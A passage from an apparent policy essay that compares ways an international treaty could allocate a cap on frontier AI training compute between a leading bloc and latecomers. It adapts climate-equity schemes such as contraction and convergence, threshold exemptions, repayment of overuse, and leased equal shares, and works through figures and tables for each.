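Faster convergence makes the first year harder for A. On the ten-year straight line, A cuts its frontier compute by 9.5% in year one. The cut is 19% on the five-year line, a third with m = 4, and more than 60% with m = 10. A's government would have to defend the cut to its companies, probably just after a difficult vote to join the treaty.

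Front-loading has one advantage for latecomers, which is that they need to trust A less. With m = 4, A makes three-quarters of its total cut within three years, so if a later government withdraws, less of the cut is left undone.

Even fast convergence stops at equal shares, so it doesn't cut A's share any further to make up for the compute A used before the treaty. In *Sharing the effort under a global carbon budget*, a report for the environmental group WWF, Höhne and Moltmann (2009) count this among the weaknesses of contraction and convergence, because the rule distinguishes countries only by their current emissions per person and ignores their historical responsibility. Pachauri's remedy wouldn't settle the past, though the better future it would give latecomers may be worth more to them than a settlement.

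### Leaving latecomers unrestricted until they catch up

Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss (2006), in *Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)*, designed the threshold variant that Wittmann later put into formulas. Developed countries start converging at once, over a period such as 40 years. A developing country gets the same number of years, but they begin only when its emissions per person reach a set percentage of the world average. Until then it may adopt a voluntary target. It can sell the difference if it emits less than the target, and it owes nothing if it emits more.

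The world average falls as rich countries cut their emissions, and the threshold falls with it. Developing countries therefore take on limits sooner if rich countries have made their cuts.

How much freedom this gives depends on how strict the climate goal is. Höhne and colleagues could set the threshold about 50% above the world average for a fairly loose goal, and roughly at the average for a stricter one. For a 2°C limit, Höhne and Moltmann had to set it 22–35% below the average. The benefit to the poorest countries was then modest, as they faced cuts after 2030 rather than after 2025 as under ordinary contraction and convergence. Developed countries had to cut emissions by about 95% between 1990 and 2050 under either plan.

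Suppose the threshold for compute is 95% of the world average, the figure Wittmann uses as an example. C starts with 10% of the cap and would reach the threshold at 75%, which is 7.5 times as much. If its frontier compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier for the world's stock of AI chips, it would get there in about 20 months. C may not manage that rate, but it isn't absurd, since under a cap of 10^28 FLOP C would need to go from about 80,000 H100s to 600,000. Almost all the convergence would then happen during C's exemption, which would end with C within four percentage points of its equal share.

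The exemption would last longer if C started lower, as it probably would under a cap on frontier training alone.

| C's starting share of the cap | Years to the threshold if C doubles every year | Years if C grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 9.6 | 5.5 |

A's share is much less predictable than under the ordinary formula, because A gets only what the others leave. At 3.3-fold growth, A's share would fall from 75% to about 51% after a year and about 9% after 20 months, when the straight line would still give it 63%. A could ask to follow its own straight line whatever C did, but then the three blocs together would use about 117% of the cap after one year.

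A government in A's position would dislike this uncertainty and could reduce it by refusing to sell chips to C. A's companies design most of the chips C would need, and every chip A withheld would leave A with a larger share of the cap. The ordinary formula gives A less reason to withhold chips.

The exemption also rewards latecomers for building quickly. That is reasonable when a country is building power stations for people without electricity, but odd in a treaty that exists because governments fear frontier training, particularly if the developers in a hurry are the least experienced.

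The exemption's main weakness, though, is its effect on countries that can't build data centres. Höhne and Moltmann see the plan's lack of surplus allowances for poor countries as a strength. Climate negotiators call such allowances "hot air", because a country that sells allowances it never needed lets the buyer emit more without anyone else emitting less. But a surplus is the only immediate benefit that a compute treaty offers a country with no data centres. On the straight line, C is entitled to 16.9% of the cap in year one and could sell whatever it didn't use. With the exemption, the unused part goes to A free of charge. The poorest latecomers would be worse off than on the straight line, which the exemption was meant to improve, and they still wouldn't be repaid for A's earlier use.

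### Paying the compute back

Another approach is to equalise each person's total allowance over the whole period, as well as the shares at the end. Gao's "one standard, two convergences", a Chinese climate proposal from 2007, takes this approach. A country may use more than an equal share at first, but must then use less than an equal share until its total per person matches that of other countries.

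*On the major proposals for carbon emission reduction and some related issues* (Ding, Duan and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the case for counting totals. It calculates that developed countries emitted 7.54 times as much carbon dioxide per person as developing countries between 1900 and 2005. In its simulations, seven international proposals would allow developed countries 2.3 to 6.7 times as much per person as developing countries from 2006 to 2050. One of the seven, by the Danish researcher Sørensen, was itself a gradual convergence ending around 2100. It gave the United States about 70 billion tonnes of carbon for the century and India about 50 billion, although India has roughly four times as many people.

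Ding and colleagues judge a proposal only by the size of this gap. Most of them worked for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and China does well on this test. The arithmetic is still a fair challenge to any gradual plan. Ten years of straight-line convergence in compute would give A about 15 times as much per person as C, a wider gap than they found in any of the seven climate proposals.

Chinese researchers have also proposed ways to run such a scheme. *Balancing the carbon budget*, a Dialogue Earth article, describes a plan from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that gives each person 2.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, counted from 1900, and includes mechanisms for balancing and financing countries' budgets. Yu et al. (2015) propose checking at the start of each year that no country's total emissions per person will exceed the world benchmark for the whole period.

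A would fail a test like that in about seven months. Its equal share of ten years' compute is 0.4 of one year's cap, which it would use up in that time at the straight line's first-year rate. Governments would therefore have to let A exceed its share and repay the excess after the convergence year.

By then A would owe 3.2 times the world's annual cap, and its own entitlement would be 4% of the cap each year. Repaying the debt would take about 80 years if A trained nothing and gave up its whole entitlement, and about 160 years if it gave up half.

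Counting compute used before the treaty would add to A's debt, but probably less than the transition does. Suppose frontier compute worldwide had grown 3.3-fold a year, A had always used 75% of it, and the cap equals the total in the base year. A's past excess would then be about one year's worth of the cap, which would take another 25 years to repay. The transition would create three times as much debt. Past use matters more in the climate case because rich countries had emitted heavily for a century before anyone proposed a treaty. Latecomers negotiating over compute would therefore do better to focus on the transition schedule than on past use.

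A climate treaty can also set a debtor's allowance below zero. Höhne and Moltmann calculate that under Greenhouse Development Rights, the plan based on income and responsibility, developed countries' allowances would be 157% below their 1990 emissions by 2050, a target they could meet partly by paying for cuts abroad. A can't do less than zero training, so the most it can hand back in any year is its own 4%, unless it buys more from the countries it is supposed to be repaying.

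The unit of repayment is a further problem, because a FLOP achieves more as algorithms improve. The treaty could measure both the debt and the repayment by what the compute could achieve when it was used. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, A's overuse in the early years would be tiny compared with what its entitlement could achieve after year ten, and A would finish repaying in about five months. If they improved 1.6-fold a year, repayment would take just under three years.

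A's negotiators would prefer the second way of counting, and C's would prefer the first. Neither measures what C has probably lost, which is the chance to build strong laboratories while the technology was new. Extra FLOP granted decades later would not restore that chance.

Repayment in compute looks like the most complete of these remedies in theory, but it is probably the least likely to happen. A's government would have to promise that its successors would stay out of frontier training for the rest of the century, which would bind people who mostly hadn't been born when A ran up the debt. Latecomers would also have little leverage over A when the repayments fell due. If nobody expected A to keep the promise, A might sign it easily, but it would be worth very little to C.

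### Equal shares at once, with payment for the rest

*Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont et al., 2023) points out that the transition period is only an add-on in some fair-share formulas. A compute treaty could apply the transition to the actual use of compute but not to entitlements. Every country would receive its population share of the cap on the first day. Country A would own 4% of the cap and would have to lease from other countries whatever else it wanted to keep using.

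Suppose A's use follows the same ten-year straight line as before, so it trains the same amount as under contraction and convergence, but it now pays for everything above 4%. If a FLOP of entitlement costs as much as renting the chips to perform it, at the $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, the payments under a cap of 10^28 would be as follows.

| Year | A's share of use | Share A has to lease | A's payment |
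|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 63.9% | $8.9 billion |
| 5 | 39.5% | 35.5% | $4.9 billion |
| 9 | 11.1% | 7.1% | $1.0 billion |
| 10 | 4% | 0% | $0 |

Over the decade A would pay about $44 billion, of which C would get $43 billion. That is less than $7 for each person in C, which would hardly matter as income but could matter a lot as a way to pay for chips. In year one C would receive about $8.6 billion, which at Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's B200 would buy the equivalent of about 580,000 H100s. C needs about 630,000 to use its full equal share. It would still have to pay for data centres, electricity and staff, and A would have to let it buy the chips. If a treaty included that permission, the payments could greatly reduce the shortage that makes C's entitlement hard to use.

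The rental price of chips is only a proxy for the value of permission to train. An auction would measure that value better. If permission were worth ten times the rental price, A would pay nearly $90 billion in the first year, close to the $100 billion a year in climate finance that rich countries promised at Copenhagen.

Under the ordinary formula, latecomers wait for A's share to fall, but equal ownership would make A depend on their consent. If they refused to lease, A would have to cut its frontier compute by about 95% overnight. Few governments would sign a treaty that exposed them to this risk. C could instead guarantee A the right to lease enough to follow the straight line down for ten years, at the auction price or a price set by an independent panel. C would still be paid but could no longer refuse to lease.

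A's government would probably object most to how visible the payments are. Contraction and convergence gives A the same compute for free, and the gift doesn't appear in any budget. With leasing, somebody in A has to send money abroad every year, including about $250 million to its main rival, B, in the first year. Charging the developers directly might help. Under cap and share, a climate plan that the Irish think tank Feasta devised in 2005, fossil fuel companies would have to buy permits, and the proceeds would be shared equally among people. If AI companies bought their permits this way, no legislature would have to vote for the transfer, although the companies would certainly lobby against it.

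Payment doesn't remove A's lead. A would still train the same models in the same years, and if early training gives it a lasting advantage, a few dollars per person is poor compensation. Latecomers could ask for part of the payment in another form, such as access to A's models or training for their engineers. A would also pay nothing for the compute it used before the treaty, unless governments added a separate charge.

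Leasing would at least give A a reason to finish the transition sooner. Each extra year, which is free under the ordinary formula, would cost A about $5 billion at the rental price, or $50 billion at ten times that price. A five-year transition would cost it about $20 billion in total instead of $44 billion, and would reduce its extra compute from 3.2 years of the world's cap to 1.4 years.
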